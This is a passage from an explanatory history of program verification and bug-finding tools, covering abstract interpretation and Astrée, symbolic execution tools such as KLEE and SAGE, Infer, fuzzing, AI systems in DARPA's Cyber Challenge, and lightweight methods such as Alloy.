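The builders of secure operating systems had to connect their code to a separate specification. Types avoid this problem because they are part of the program. Programmers have to decide what a function accepts and returns anyway, and type inference means they don't have to write much of it down. In the JavaScript study, exposing a bug took an average of 1.7 extra symbols or words with Flow and 2.4 with TypeScript.

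Type checkers also give quick feedback, usually pointing to a suspect line within seconds or minutes, and programmers need no training in logic to respond. The compiler constructs a new proof after every change, so the one-line changes that De Millo and colleagues saw as an obstacle to program proof are not a problem here.

Finally, teams could adopt these type systems gradually. A JavaScript project can switch to TypeScript one file at a time, and Google decided to use Rust for new Android code without converting the existing C and C++. The existing code remained as unsafe as before, but Google could benefit from Rust without first rewriting the operating system.

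## Abstract interpretation and sound static analysis

A type can guarantee that a variable holds a whole number, but usually not that the number is never 0 when the program divides by it. A static analyzer, which examines a program without running it, can often determine whether division by 0 is possible by working out which values each variable may take. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, the theory behind the most rigorous analyzers, in 1977.

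Abstract interpretation came directly from program proof. Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, recalls that Radhia Cousot went to a summer school in 1973 where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing the invariants the proofs needed. She thought a computer could calculate the invariants instead. Floyd's proposed verifying program would still have required the programmer to supply an assertion in every innermost loop, the step she wanted to automate.

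### Running a loop on intervals

Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. One simple description is an interval, such as [1, 3], which stands for 1, 2 and 3. Each operation then needs an interval version. If x is in [1, 3] and y is in [10, 20], then x + y is in [11, 23]. The interval version must cover every result the real operation could give, and it may cover more.

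One of Cousot's examples is a loop that counts up to a limit, here 100:

```
i := 1;
while i < 100 do i := i + 1
```

The analyzer looks for an interval that contains i every time the program reaches the loop's test. The program can get there from the first line or from the end of the loop body, so the analyzer takes the join of the intervals from those two paths, which is the smallest interval containing both.

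| Step | Interval for i | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [1, 1] | first line |
| First pass | [1, 2] | the body turns [1, 1] into [2, 2]; join with [1, 1] |
| Second pass | [1, 3] | the body turns [1, 2] into [2, 3]; join with [1, 1] |
| Widening | [1, max] | the upper bound keeps rising, so jump to the largest number the machine can store |
| Narrowing | [1, 100] | the test cuts [1, max] to [1, 99]; the body turns that into [2, 100]; join with [1, 1] |
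| Check | [1, 100] | another pass changes nothing |

Widening is the Cousots' main invention. Without it, analyzing this loop would take 99 passes, and analyzing one that counts to a billion would take almost a billion. The jump is safe because it only makes the interval larger. Narrowing then recovers some of the lost precision. The result, 1 ≤ i ≤ 100, is a loop invariant of the kind Hoare supplied by hand. The loop stops only when i is at least 100, so i must then be exactly 100.

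Compiler researchers already had methods for tracking simpler facts, such as which variables always hold the same constant. Cousot says that none of these methods used widening, so none could handle intervals, and that some of the published methods contained errors. The Cousots proved that their own analysis always stops and that its intervals always contain the variables' actual values.

### False alarms and richer domains

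Covering too much leads to false alarms. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the project page for an analyzer that Cousot's group built in Paris, gives an example much like this one, in which X can be any whole number from 0 up:

```
B := (X = 0);
if not B then Y := 1 / X
```

The division is safe, because the program reaches it only when X is not 0. But an analyzer that keeps one interval per variable records only that B is true or false and that X is in [0, max]. It has no record of the link between them, so it warns of a possible division by zero. The remedy is to keep a separate interval for X for each value of B:

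| B | X |
|---|---|
| true | [0, 0] |
| false | [1, max] |

Only the second row applies inside the branch, so the alarm disappears. But the table doubles in size with each Boolean variable added, so 20 of them would need more than a million rows. Astrée's developers found by experiment that tables of at most three Booleans worked well.

Each kind of description is called an abstract domain. Intervals are one domain and these tables are another. A third, the octagon domain, records facts of the form ±x ± y ≤ c about pairs of variables. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) shows why a flight-control program might need it. A rate limiter makes an output follow an input between −128 and 128, but lets it move by at most 16 at each tick of the clock. An analysis that uses only intervals cannot rule out the output rising by 16 at every tick forever. The output actually rises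 by 16 only when the input is at least 16 above it, so it can never pass 128. Octagons capture enough of this relationship to prove that the output stays between −261 and 261. That is about twice the true range, but enough to rule out an overflow, meaning a result too large for the machine to store.

### From Ariane 5 to Airbus

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software had tried to convert a number to a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value such an integer can hold. After the failure, Alain Deutsch built an analyzer based on abstract interpretation at INRIA, the French national computing institute. In January 1999, Deutsch and Daniel Pilaud brought it to market as Polyspace, which the software company MathWorks later bought.

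Airbus used Polyspace but got too many false alarms. A European research project proposed improvements, and according to Cousot the makers of Polyspace were reluctant to adopt them. Cousot's group therefore started its own analyzer, Astrée, in late 2001.

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007, first presented in 2003) describes Astrée's first large test, on a program with 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. The group's earlier prototype had raised 1,200 false alarms on the program, while Astrée raised 11, or 3 on some versions. Reusing information from previous runs cut the analysis time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes.

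Delmas and Souyris report in *Astrée* that Airbus engineers then tried the analyzer themselves on a program of about 200,000 lines. The first run raised 467 alarms, which the engineers removed in stages.

- **467 to 327.** One frequently used routine made the analyzer widen too eagerly. A range of a few thousand grew 200-fold after one use and reached the largest possible number after the next. The tool's developers added an option to widen half as often.
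- **327 to 11.** An interpolation routine divided by the gap between neighbouring entries in a table. The gap was always more than 1, but the analyzer had merged all the entries together and could not rule out 0. The engineers added two directives that made it treat each entry separately.
- **11 to 0.** At least one of the last alarms was genuine. The code checked that two hardware inputs were large enough, then read them again and divided by their sum. Both could have dropped to 0 in between.

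The published results show how analysis time grew with program size.

| Program | Lines of C | Time per run | Final alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First large test | 132,000 | 1 h 40 min | 11 | Blanchet and colleagues |
| Airbus A340 flight control, November 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | 0 | École Normale Supérieure |
| Three control programs, 2005 | 70,000 | 46 min | 0 | Cousot and colleagues |
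| | 226,000 | 3 h 57 min | 0 | |
| | 400,000 | 11 h 48 min | 0 | |
| Airbus's own trial | 200,000 | about 6 h | 0 | Delmas and Souyris |

Airbus also used Astrée on the flight-control code of the A380 before that aircraft's first flight in April 2005.

### What soundness guarantees

If a sound analyzer raises no alarms, no execution of the program can contain an error of the kinds it checks for. For Astrée, these include division by zero, arithmetic overflow, reading or writing outside an array, and other operations that the C standard leaves undefined. But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the program does what it is meant to do, so software that turned an aircraft left when the pilot steered right could pass without an alarm.

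The guarantee also rests on assumptions:

- **The language.** The 2005 version excluded programs that request memory while running, call themselves without limit or use C's standard libraries.
- **The machine.** Computers round fractions and large numbers, so Astrée has to allow for every possible rounding error. The project page gives a short C program in which (x + 1) − (x − 1) comes out as 134,217,728 instead of 2.
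- **The surroundings.** Engineers must supply the range of every sensor reading and the longest time the program will run. Airbus's trial assumed at most 3.6 million clock ticks, which is ten hours if a tick lasts a hundredth of a second.

The Ariane 5 failure shows how much a program analysis depends on assumptions about the program's environment. The guidance software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path had kept a particular number small enough to fit into 16 bits. An interval analyzer can easily check such a conversion for overflow, but if engineers had given it the ranges for Ariane 4, it would have found no overflow.

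A single unexplained alarm also weakens the proof. After each alarm, Astrée continues as if the error had not happened, because a program's behaviour after such an error is unpredictable. Delmas and Souyris give the example of a write to position i of a four-element array, where i may be as high as 10. Astrée warns about the write and then assumes that i is at most 3. If the error can really happen, the write might change another variable to 0 and cause a division by zero later, which Astrée would not warn about. Engineers must therefore resolve every alarm before they can claim the program is free of these errors.

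### Credit towards certification

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to show regulators that the software meets a long list of verification objectives, usually DO-178 from the US standards body RTCA. The 1992 version, DO-178B, relied mainly on testing and human review. Its successor, DO-178C, came with RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), which explains how a maker may use theorem proving, model checking or abstract interpretation instead.

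The supplement lets manufacturers use formal methods "for credit", so a proof can count towards an objective that would otherwise require tests or reviews. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, describes the principle as "at least as good as" the conventional approach. The supplement accepts only sound methods as formal analysis, which rules out bug finders such as Coverity and Infer, whose developers accept some missed errors in return for fewer false alarms. Manufacturers must also show that the tool is reliable enough. AbsInt, the German company that has sold Astrée since 2009, advertises documents for this purpose in *Relation to safety standards*.

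Certification credit is limited to what the analysis proves. *Obtaining DO-178C Certification Credits by Static Program Analysis* lists mainly non-functional hazards, such as run-time errors, missed deadlines and stack overflows. A manufacturer still has to show by other means that the software meets its requirements.

Airbus was using Astrée at least seven years before the supplement appeared, so these rules did not create the demand for it. Airbus also helped shape the guidance. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who describe the drafting, came from Airbus, NASA, an engine-controls company and the French aerospace laboratory Onera. Certification already required Airbus to verify its software thoroughly, and Delmas and Souyris explain that testing was becoming too expensive as programs grew. A proof that replaced some tests could therefore save money, whereas proving a secure kernel mostly added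 to its price.

### Why Astrée had to specialise

Even a low rate of false alarms is too high for this work. According to the project page, general-purpose analyzers typically raised false alarms on 10 to 20 percent of a program's basic operations. At 1 percent, a program with 100,000 operations would produce 1,000 false alarms, and someone would have to trace each one back through the code. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that at a 5 percent rate, clearing the false alarms in a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years.

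Rice's theorem rules out a perfect analyzer for all programs, but not one that does well on a particular family. Astrée's developers chose a family of control programs that engineers draw as block diagrams and translate into C with a tool. At each clock tick, these programs read their sensors, compute and write their outputs. The developers' main example was a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced alarms to their causes and improved the analyzer each time. One improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because the same few patterns kept recurring.

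Digital filters, which smooth out noisy signals, were one such pattern. A typical filter computes a new value from its last two values, x and y, and an input t:

new x = 1.5x − 0.7y + t,  new y = old x

Suppose t stays between −1 and 1. If x and y are both between −10 and 10, interval arithmetic gives a range of ±23 for the new x, then ±42.5 after the next step, and so on without limit. The real values do not grow like this, because each step rotates and shrinks the set of possible pairs (x, y). A rectangle's corners stick out after the rotation, but a suitable ellipse maps into itself. Blanchet and colleagues proved a general rule for choosing one. In this case it gives

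x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y² ≤ 37.5

If the filter starts at zero, every later pair satisfies this inequality, which keeps x between −14 and 14, ignoring rounding. The developers built a domain for such ellipses, and the filter alarms disappeared. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas connect other domains to traits of the same family. For example, a clock domain relies on limited flight time to show that a counter that rises at most once per tick cannot overflow.

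This precision did not transfer automatically to other software. When Delmas and Souyris analysed a program that reformatted data between aircraft systems, Astrée raised few false alarms, but they could not remove one of these without a change to the tool. They concluded that such a tool "requires a one-to-one customer-supplier relationship". Astrée's developers expected to completely redesign its memory model for programs that run several tasks at once. The resulting tool, *AstréeA*, needed new abstractions for each new family of programs or way of scheduling tasks.

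Astrée has since become a more general product. Cousot, one of its inventors, reports that it now handles C++ as well as C, has thousands of licensed users and can analyse more than 10 million lines in an hour. That is about 300 times the rate of the largest run in 2005, although the programs and computers differ. These figures give little indication of how many alarms users have to investigate.

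### Abstract domains for neural networks

In 2018 researchers at ETH Zurich began applying abstract interpretation to neural networks. A simple network is in some ways easier to analyze than a C program, because it has no loops or pointers. It multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and passes each sum through a simple function, often max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with 0.

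False alarms arise here too. Take a tiny network with an input x between −1 and 1, which computes h = max(0, x) and outputs 2h − x. The output is always between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts h in [0, 1] and so the output in [−1, 3]. A richer domain keeps three linear facts about h:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ x,  h ≤ (x + 1)/2

Adding the first two gives 2h ≥ x, so the output is at least 0. Doubling the third gives 2h ≤ x + 1, so the output is at most 1. In a larger network these bounds loosen with each layer, and the verifier may have to split the problem into cases, such as x < 0 and x ≥ 0, and bound each one separately. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with such splitting, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

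Verifiers usually try to prove local robustness, which means that for a given picture the network labels correctly, no change of up to, say, 1 percent in the brightness of each pixel can alter the label. Such a proof covers more pictures than anyone could test, but all of them look almost identical to the original. Astrée's developers could take their specification from the C standard, which defines what counts as an error in any C program. Nobody has a comparable definition of which pictures show a stop sign, so a network can be provably robust around thousands of test pictures and still misread a stop sign in a new one.

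## Verification engines turned into bug finders

Airbus needed complete proofs from Astrée, but finding bugs doesn't require a complete proof. One input that crashes the program is useful even if the tool never examined most of the code. From the 1990s, researchers took engines designed to prove that a program has no errors and used them to search for such inputs.

### From a path to an input

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols in place of concrete inputs. Take this C function:

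```
int f(int x, int y) {
  int d = x - 3 * y;
  if (y > 100)
    if (d == 7)
      abort();      // crash
  return 0;
}
```

The tool leaves x and y unknown and records d as x − 3y. At each `if` it follows both branches and notes what must be true for the program to take each one. The requirements along a path make up its path condition, which the tool passes to an SMT solver that looks for numbers satisfying it.

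| Path condition | Result | Input the solver might return |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 100 | returns 0 | x = 0, y = 0 |
| y > 100 and x − 3y ≠ 7 | returns 0 | x = 0, y = 101 |
| y > 100 and x − 3y = 7 | crash | x = 310, y = 101 |

The real function crashes when run on 310 and 101, so this warning cannot be a false alarm. Random 32-bit inputs would trigger the crash about once in 8.6 billion tries.

If the solver had shown that no numbers satisfy the last condition, the table would have been a proof that the function never crashes. But a program with n independent branches has up to 2ⁿ paths, and loops can add more without limit, so tools usually run out of time before they explore every path. Even one unexplored path leaves a proof incomplete, but a tool used to find bugs misses only the bugs on the paths it skips.

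James King of IBM described symbolic execution in 1976 as a practical middle course between testing and proof. It became practical for large programs only in the 2000s, when computers were faster and solvers much better.

### The solvers behind the tools

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver, which handles only true and false, with procedures for arithmetic and other kinds of data. Suppose the formula is

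y > 100 and (y < 50 or x − 3y = 7)

The SAT solver treats the three comparisons as letters, so it works on "A and (B or C)". It might first try making A and B true. The arithmetic procedure finds that no number is both above 100 and below 50, so the solver adds a rule that A and B cannot both hold. The SAT solver then tries A and C, and the arithmetic procedure finds y = 101 and x = 310.

Once researchers could translate programs into formulas, each improvement in solvers helped many tools at once, though some formulas are still too hard for any solver. ESC/Java used a prover called Simplify, KLEE used STP, and SAGE used Z3, which de Moura had written with Nikolaj Bjørner. SLAM and Amazon's access-policy checker Zelkova also depend on automatic solvers.

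Solving is often the slowest part of the work. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008) report in *KLEE* that it initially took 92 percent of their tool's running time. They cut an average run from 300 seconds to 20 by dropping irrelevant conditions and reusing earlier answers. For example, when i < j, j < 20 and k > 0, the solver does not need the condition on k to determine whether i can be 20.

### Giving up soundness

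A research group at the computer maker Compaq built ESC/Java. It turned each part of a Java program into a formula that was supposed to be true if nothing could go wrong, then used Simplify to try to prove the formula. When the proof failed, ESC/Java used the failed attempt to write a warning. Programmers supplied preconditions and other facts as short comments, such as `requires input != null`.

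Flanagan, Leino and colleagues (2002) argued in *Extended Static Checking for Java* that a checker only had to find enough errors to justify the effort of using it. They thought it was a mistake to insist that it catch every error or never raise a false alarm, since code review and testing met neither standard.

Proving a loop correct requires a loop invariant, and even expert users had trouble writing good ones. By default, ESC/Java therefore gave up proof and examined only a single pass through each loop, plus one more check of the loop's condition. On one of the group's own programs, examining a second pass took 20 percent longer and produced one interesting new warning. Examining five passes doubled the time and found nothing more.

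One pass through a loop is often enough to expose a bug because the tool considers every possible input to that pass. In the group's example, a loop searches a list for its smallest number but starts at position 1 and runs through position n, where n is the list's length. Java numbers positions from 0, so if the list has only one number, the first pass reads past the end.

Programs needed 40 to 100 comments per thousand lines, which took a lot of work to write. One member of the group spent three weeks annotating 30,000 lines, found about half a dozen errors, and judged that they had not been worth the time. The tool caught another half dozen later, as the group changed the program. Flanagan and colleagues were unsure whether ESC/Java would be worth the effort for mainstream programmers.

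In 2004, Edmund Clarke, Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda presented CBMC, which applies bounded model checking to C. It copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and translates the result into a formula about individual bits. For example, if a loop writes to positions 0 to n − 1 of a four-element array, where n is at most 10, CBMC finds no error with three copies of the body. With five copies, it finds that the program writes past the end of the array when n = 5.

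CBMC can also check whether any input would need more copies than it has made. If the array had ten elements, ten copies would cover every case, and finding no error would be a proof. CBMC can therefore be a bug finder or a verifier, depending on whether the bound covers every possible run.

### KLEE and the Coreutils

Cadar and colleagues tested KLEE for about an hour on each of the 89 programs in the GNU Coreutils, the basic commands of many Unix systems, such as `ls` for listing files. These were among the most heavily used and tested open-source programs.

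| | KLEE's tests | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | about 89 hours | built up over 15 years |
| Share of all lines run | 84.5% | 67.7% |
| Programs with every line run | 16 | 1 |

KLEE found ten crashing bugs, three of which dated from 1992 or earlier. One was in `pr`, which lays out text for printing. To fill a gap up to the next tab stop, `pr` computed the number of spaces as

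T − (position mod T)

where T is the tab width. It stored the spaces in a block of memory with room for T characters. That is enough when the position is positive. But backspaces can make the position negative, and in C the remainder is then negative too. With T = 8 and a position of −3, the program writes 8 − (−3) = 11 characters into a space for 8. Few human testers would think of a file that begins with backspaces and then a tab.

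Running a line doesn't show that its result is right. KLEE checked for crashes and similar errors, while the developers' tests usually compared a program's output with the correct output. Cadar and colleagues partly made up for this by comparing 67 of the programs with their counterparts in Busybox, a suite for small devices that was meant to behave the same way. Each counterpart served as a specification, so nobody had to write one. When KLEE found an input on which a program and its counterpart differed, at least one was probably wrong.

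### SAGE at Microsoft

Windows could read hundreds of file formats, and a mistake in the code for any of them might let an attacker take over a computer with a malicious file, such as a picture. Microsoft's testers relied on fuzzing, in which they made random changes to valid files and checked whether the altered files caused crashes.

SAGE added symbolic execution. It runs the program on a valid file and records every branch that depends on the file's contents. It then reverses one condition at a time and uses Z3 to look for a file that would take the other branch. For example, a toy program reads four characters, checks each one separately against the matching character in "bad!", and crashes only if all four checks succeed. From the input "good", SAGE produces "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!" in one round, then repeats the process on each. The program has only 16 paths, one of which leads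 to the crash.

In *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (2008), Godefroid, Levin and Molnar report that an early version of their tool, SAGE, had found more than 30 new bugs in large Windows applications. They also tested it on a known flaw in the code for animated cursors, which had forced Microsoft to issue an emergency patch in April 2007. Extensive random fuzzing had missed the flaw. SAGE had no information about the cursor format, but after 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 tests it produced a file that caused a crash.

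According to its developers, SAGE later found about a third of the bugs that Microsoft discovered by fuzzing files during the development of Windows 7. Testers usually ran SAGE last, so random fuzzing and static analysis had already missed those bugs. By 2012, SAGE had used more than 300 machine-years of computing and sent over a billion conditions to its solver. In a talk, Godefroid (2012) listed other tools based on the same method, with uses including studying malware and testing web applications.

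### Infer and the timing of warnings

Facebook's Infer descends more directly from program proof. It grew out of separation logic, in which P ∗ Q means that memory divides into two separate parts, one satisfying P and the other Q. The logic's main rule is

if {P} program {Q}, then {P ∗ R} program {Q ∗ R}

provided the program doesn't change any variable that R mentions. A proof about one procedure can therefore ignore all the memory the procedure never touches.

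Infer uses this to work out a precondition and postcondition for each procedure automatically, whereas ESC/Java's users wrote such conditions by hand. Infer can then check a small change to a program with millions of lines without reanalyzing the rest, usually within about 15 minutes.

Facebook bought the startup behind Infer in 2013. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team first ran Infer on the whole Android app every night and assigned 20 to 30 of its warnings to developers. The team believed that fewer than 20 percent were false alarms, but the developers fixed almost none of them. When the team had the same analysis, with the same false-alarm rate, comment on each proposed change during code review, the fix rate rose to over 70 percent.

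Developers explained that a nightly report forced them to switch from their current work to different code, which somebody else might have written. A comment during code review reached the developer who made the change while they still remembered the code. This was not a controlled experiment, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. By 2019, Facebook's developers had fixed more than 100,000 issues that Infer reported.

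Infer's data-race checker, RacerD, began as a tool for proving that code had no races. Its developers planned to launch it after almost two years, but ten months in, engineers converting the Android app to run several threads at once asked for help sooner. The developers gave up on proof and built a fast tool that reported likely races. Its reports led to over 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018.

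### A logic for the presence of bugs

*Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) points out that Infer was built on separation logic, which proves the absence of bugs, but Facebook used Infer to report their presence. A proof could fail because the program had a bug or because the prover was too weak, and Infer's developers relied on rules of thumb to tell which.

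Peter O'Hearn, one of the inventors of separation logic, published a remedy in 2020 after several years of work on these tools. His incorrectness logic reverses the meaning of Hoare's triple:

- **Hoare's {P} program {Q}.** Every final state the program can reach from a state in P is in Q.
- **O'Hearn's [P] program [Q].** The program can reach every state in Q from some state in P.

*Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024) illustrates the difference with a program that starts with y = 0 and sets y to 42 only if x is even. The result "y = 42" is invalid in O'Hearn's logic because it includes the state x = 1, y = 42, which the program cannot reach. The result "y = 42 and x is even" is valid.

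Narrowing "x is even" to "x = 6" would also be valid, since every state in the smaller set is still reachable. A tool based on this logic may therefore ignore some paths or stop after a few passes through a loop, and any error it proves will still be real. ESC/Java and CBMC had used such shortcuts for years, though they are unsound in Hoare's logic. Edsko de Vries and Vasileios Koutavas had studied an equivalent triple in 2011, but for specifying randomized algorithms.

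RacerD's developers also deployed the tool before working out its theory. They later proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealized version would report no false alarms. The keynote slides *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* present this result as a step towards incorrectness logic.

Le and colleagues then showed that the theory could produce a new tool. Their analyzer, Pulse-X, generally reports an error only if it can happen whatever the caller does. It would not normally report a function that crashes when given a null address, for example, because perhaps no caller ever passes one. Pulse-X found 15 new bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the maintainers fixed them all. One maintainer at first rejected a report, saying that the memory-allocation function involved stops the program if it fails. But OpenSSL had two functions with that name, and the faulty code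 could call the one that lets the program continue. At Meta, developers fixed more than 80 percent of the null-pointer errors that a related tool reported, though these numbered only in the tens.

### Rivals that owed little to proof

Coverity, a company that grew out of Stanford research, sold a bug finder that was never meant to prove programs correct. It looked for broken rules, such as a program locking a resource and never unlocking it, and skipped code that was hard to analyze. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) report in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that Coverity had about 700 customers with more than a billion lines of code between them. Dawson Engler co-wrote both this paper and the KLEE paper.

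Coverity's experience suggests that deeper analysis can make a commercial tool worse. Users ignored the tool if more than about 30 percent of its warnings were false, and they tended to dismiss any warning they didn't understand as false. The company therefore dropped some sophisticated checks that worked. For years it did not report concurrency errors, because they were easier to find than to explain. One of its most celebrated finds needed hardly any analysis. A programmer had written `geteuid == 0` instead of `geteuid() == 0`, which let any local user of the X Window System take full control of the machine.

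Fuzzing owed even less to logic. Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin started it in the late 1980s, inspired by noise on a telephone line that garbled what he typed and crashed programs. A major improvement was to keep any changed input that reached new code and change it further. The fuzzer AFL, released in 2013, made this approach popular.

The toy program that crashes on "bad!" shows how much this helps. If each try changes one randomly chosen character of the improved fuzzer's best input so far to one of 256 possible values, the fuzzer needs an average of 256 tries to find the first correct character, then 341, 512 and 1,024 for the other three.

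| Method | Tries to reach "bad!" |
|---|---|
| Four random characters each time | about 4.3 billion on average |
| Fuzzing that keeps inputs reaching new code | about 2,100 on average |
| Symbolic execution | at most 16 |

Each try takes a fuzzer much less computation, so it may well be faster here. It would do far worse on the function f above, where d must equal 7, because the fuzzer can't tell when a guess is close, while a solver works out the answer. Microsoft used both methods, starting with simple fuzzing and moving to SAGE when the easy bugs were gone.

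### AI agents as bug finders

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested AI on this work in its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes the goal as building fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, and their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

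The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. DARPA gives the success rates as 86 and 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent in the 2024 semifinal. Those rates imply 63 planted flaws, but the agency's slides for the results ceremony, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, put the number at 70, which lowers the rates to 77 and 61 percent. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, compared with one in the semifinal.

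The AI systems did not replace the older tools. The winning entry, from Team Atlanta, combined language models with fuzzing, static analysis and symbolic execution. According to DARPA's slides, the finalists spent $359,000 in total, of which $82,000, or 23 percent, went to language models. The rest went to computing, presumably much of it to run conventional tools. The scores therefore don't show how much the language models contributed by themselves. They also reflect the models of mid-2025, and AI systems have since become much more capable.

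After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams up to $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important open-source software and to work with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the programme ended in March 2026. DARPA therefore paid at most about $17,000 per vulnerability, well within the range of rewards companies offer human researchers for reporting flaws. AI systems have also found bugs as a side effect of writing full correctness proofs for software libraries.

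## Lightweight formal methods and partial specifications

Bug finders such as KLEE mostly look for crashes and similar errors. To catch a program that runs without crashing but gives the wrong answer, a tool needs a specification, and complete ones take a lot of work. Lightweight formal methods are a compromise in which people specify only the parts or properties of a system that worry them most, and check those without seeking a full proof.

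### The case for partial methods

In April 1996 the magazine *Computer* printed a collection of short articles on formal methods. One of them, *Acceptance of Formal Methods* (Dill and Rushby, 1996), called their effect on mainstream software design disappointing. Another, *Lightweight formal methods* (Jackson and Wing, 1996), proposed a remedy. Jackson and Wing estimated that a proof usually cost about ten times as much as the specification, which alone was often more than a project could afford. They thought full verification was too expensive outside safety-critical work, and that the realistic aim was to catch serious design errors while they were cheap to fix. They recommended settling for less in four respects:

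- **Language.** A specification language should leave out features that tools cannot analyse, even if people can then express less in it.
- **Modelling.** Engineers should formalise only the details that justify the cost, and decide beforehand which risks the model should reduce.
- **Analysis.** Tools should give up the ability to find proofs before they give up the ability to detect errors, since most specifications contain errors.
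- **Composition.** A large system needs several partial specifications that fit together. Jackson and Wing admitted that nobody understood this well.

Critics objected that this reduced analysis to testing, since a clean result guarantees nothing if the tool may miss errors. Jackson and Wing accepted the loss of that guarantee but replied that the main flaw of testing is that it samples a tiny fraction of cases and so misses bugs. They argued that a model checker that exhausts an enormous number of states finds bugs much more reliably. This is a good answer for a team that wants to improve a design, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know that no errors remain, as Airbus did when it used Astrée.

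### Alloy and the small-scope hypothesis

Jackson's tool began in 1995 as Nitpick and became Alloy in 1999. *The Alloyed Joys of Software Engineering Research* (Jackson, 2017) traces Alloy's origins to Oxford, the home of the specification language Z, and Pittsburgh, the home of the model checker SMV. Alloy describes a system as sets of objects and relations between them.

Suppose a designer wants the computers in a network to form a single ring, so that a message passed from one computer to the next reaches them all. The designer requires every computer to have exactly one successor and one predecessor, and forbids any computer from being its own successor. These rules don't guarantee a single ring, because four computers could satisfy them by forming two separate pairs.

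```
sig Node { succ: one Node }
fact { all n: Node | one succ.n and n.succ != n }
assert OneRing { all n: Node | Node in n.^succ }
check OneRing for 5
```

Line 1 gives every node one successor. In line 2, `succ.n` means the nodes whose successor is n, so the line requires every node to have exactly one predecessor and not be its own successor. Line 3 is the claim that following successors from any node eventually reaches every node. Line 4 makes Alloy search for a counterexample among all networks of up to five nodes. It can find one with four nodes, in which A and B point to each other and C and D do the same, because the rules allow two separate rings.

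Alloy represents each possible arrow between nodes as one bit and passes the resulting formula to a SAT solver, instead of listing the networks one by one. Five nodes have 25 possible arrows, counting arrows from a node to itself, so there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sets of arrows. A design with five such relations has 2¹²⁵ (about 4 × 10³⁷) possible combinations.

The limit of five reflects the small-scope hypothesis that most design errors show up in some small instance. A designer can still set the limit too low. With a limit of three, the check above finds nothing, because two or three nodes that obey the rules always form a single ring. The main evidence for the hypothesis is that in many case studies, a small limit would have found every bug that larger limits found. But bugs that appear only in instances too large to check would not show up in such studies.

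### The Chord protocol

There was a similar flaw in Chord, a well-known network protocol that lets computers find data spread among them without a central index. The computers form a ring ordered by their identifying numbers, and they have to keep repairing it as others join or fail. The 2001 paper that introduced Chord listed "provable correctness" among its distinguishing features.

Pamela Zave of AT&T Laboratories modelled the Chord protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy. *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (Zave, 2012) reports that no published version was correct, even under the Chord papers' own assumptions about failures. A correct version would always restore a single ordered ring eventually if members stopped joining and failing.

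One of Zave's counterexamples starts with two members, numbered 25 and 60. Each stores its successor and, as a backup, its successor's successor, which here is the member itself.

| Stage | Successor of 25 | Backup of 25 | Successor of 60 | Backup of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | 60 | 25 | 25 | 60 |
| 31 and 19 join | 31 | 25 | 19 | 60 |
| 31 and 19 fail | 25 | – | 60 | – |

The old members adopt the newcomers as successors, but the newcomers fail before the old members refresh their backups. Each old member then becomes its own successor. This leaves two rings of one member each, which the protocol never rejoins. Larger rings with an even number of members can split in the same way.

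The 2001 version of Chord guaranteed none of the seven properties that its designers had claimed would always hold. In lecture slides from 2010, *Lightweight Modeling in Promela/Spin and Alloy*, Zave noted that the only "proof" was informal and covered members joining but not failing. Chord had many readers and users of the kind De Millo and colleagues relied on to test a result, and its paper won an award for lasting influence in 2011.

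Alloy did not find these failures automatically, because it could search only sequences of fewer than five events and a typical counterexample took 20. Zave worked backwards by hand from a broken ring and then used Alloy to check the sequence. The errors appeared in small networks, as the small-scope hypothesis predicts, but only after long sequences of events.

The flaw's practical importance is also uncertain. In a review printed with the paper, David Wetherall of the University of Washington pointed out that working systems must survive worse failures than the model allowed, and may have their own ways to repair a broken ring. *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) later gave the first specification of a correct version.

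### Property-based testing

Alloy checks a design, but programmers may still make mistakes when they turn it into code. Property-based testing checks the code itself against a partial specification. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced it in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell, and Hypothesis later brought it to Python. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe such a test as an approximation of the statement

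for every input x, if pre(x) then P(x, f(x))

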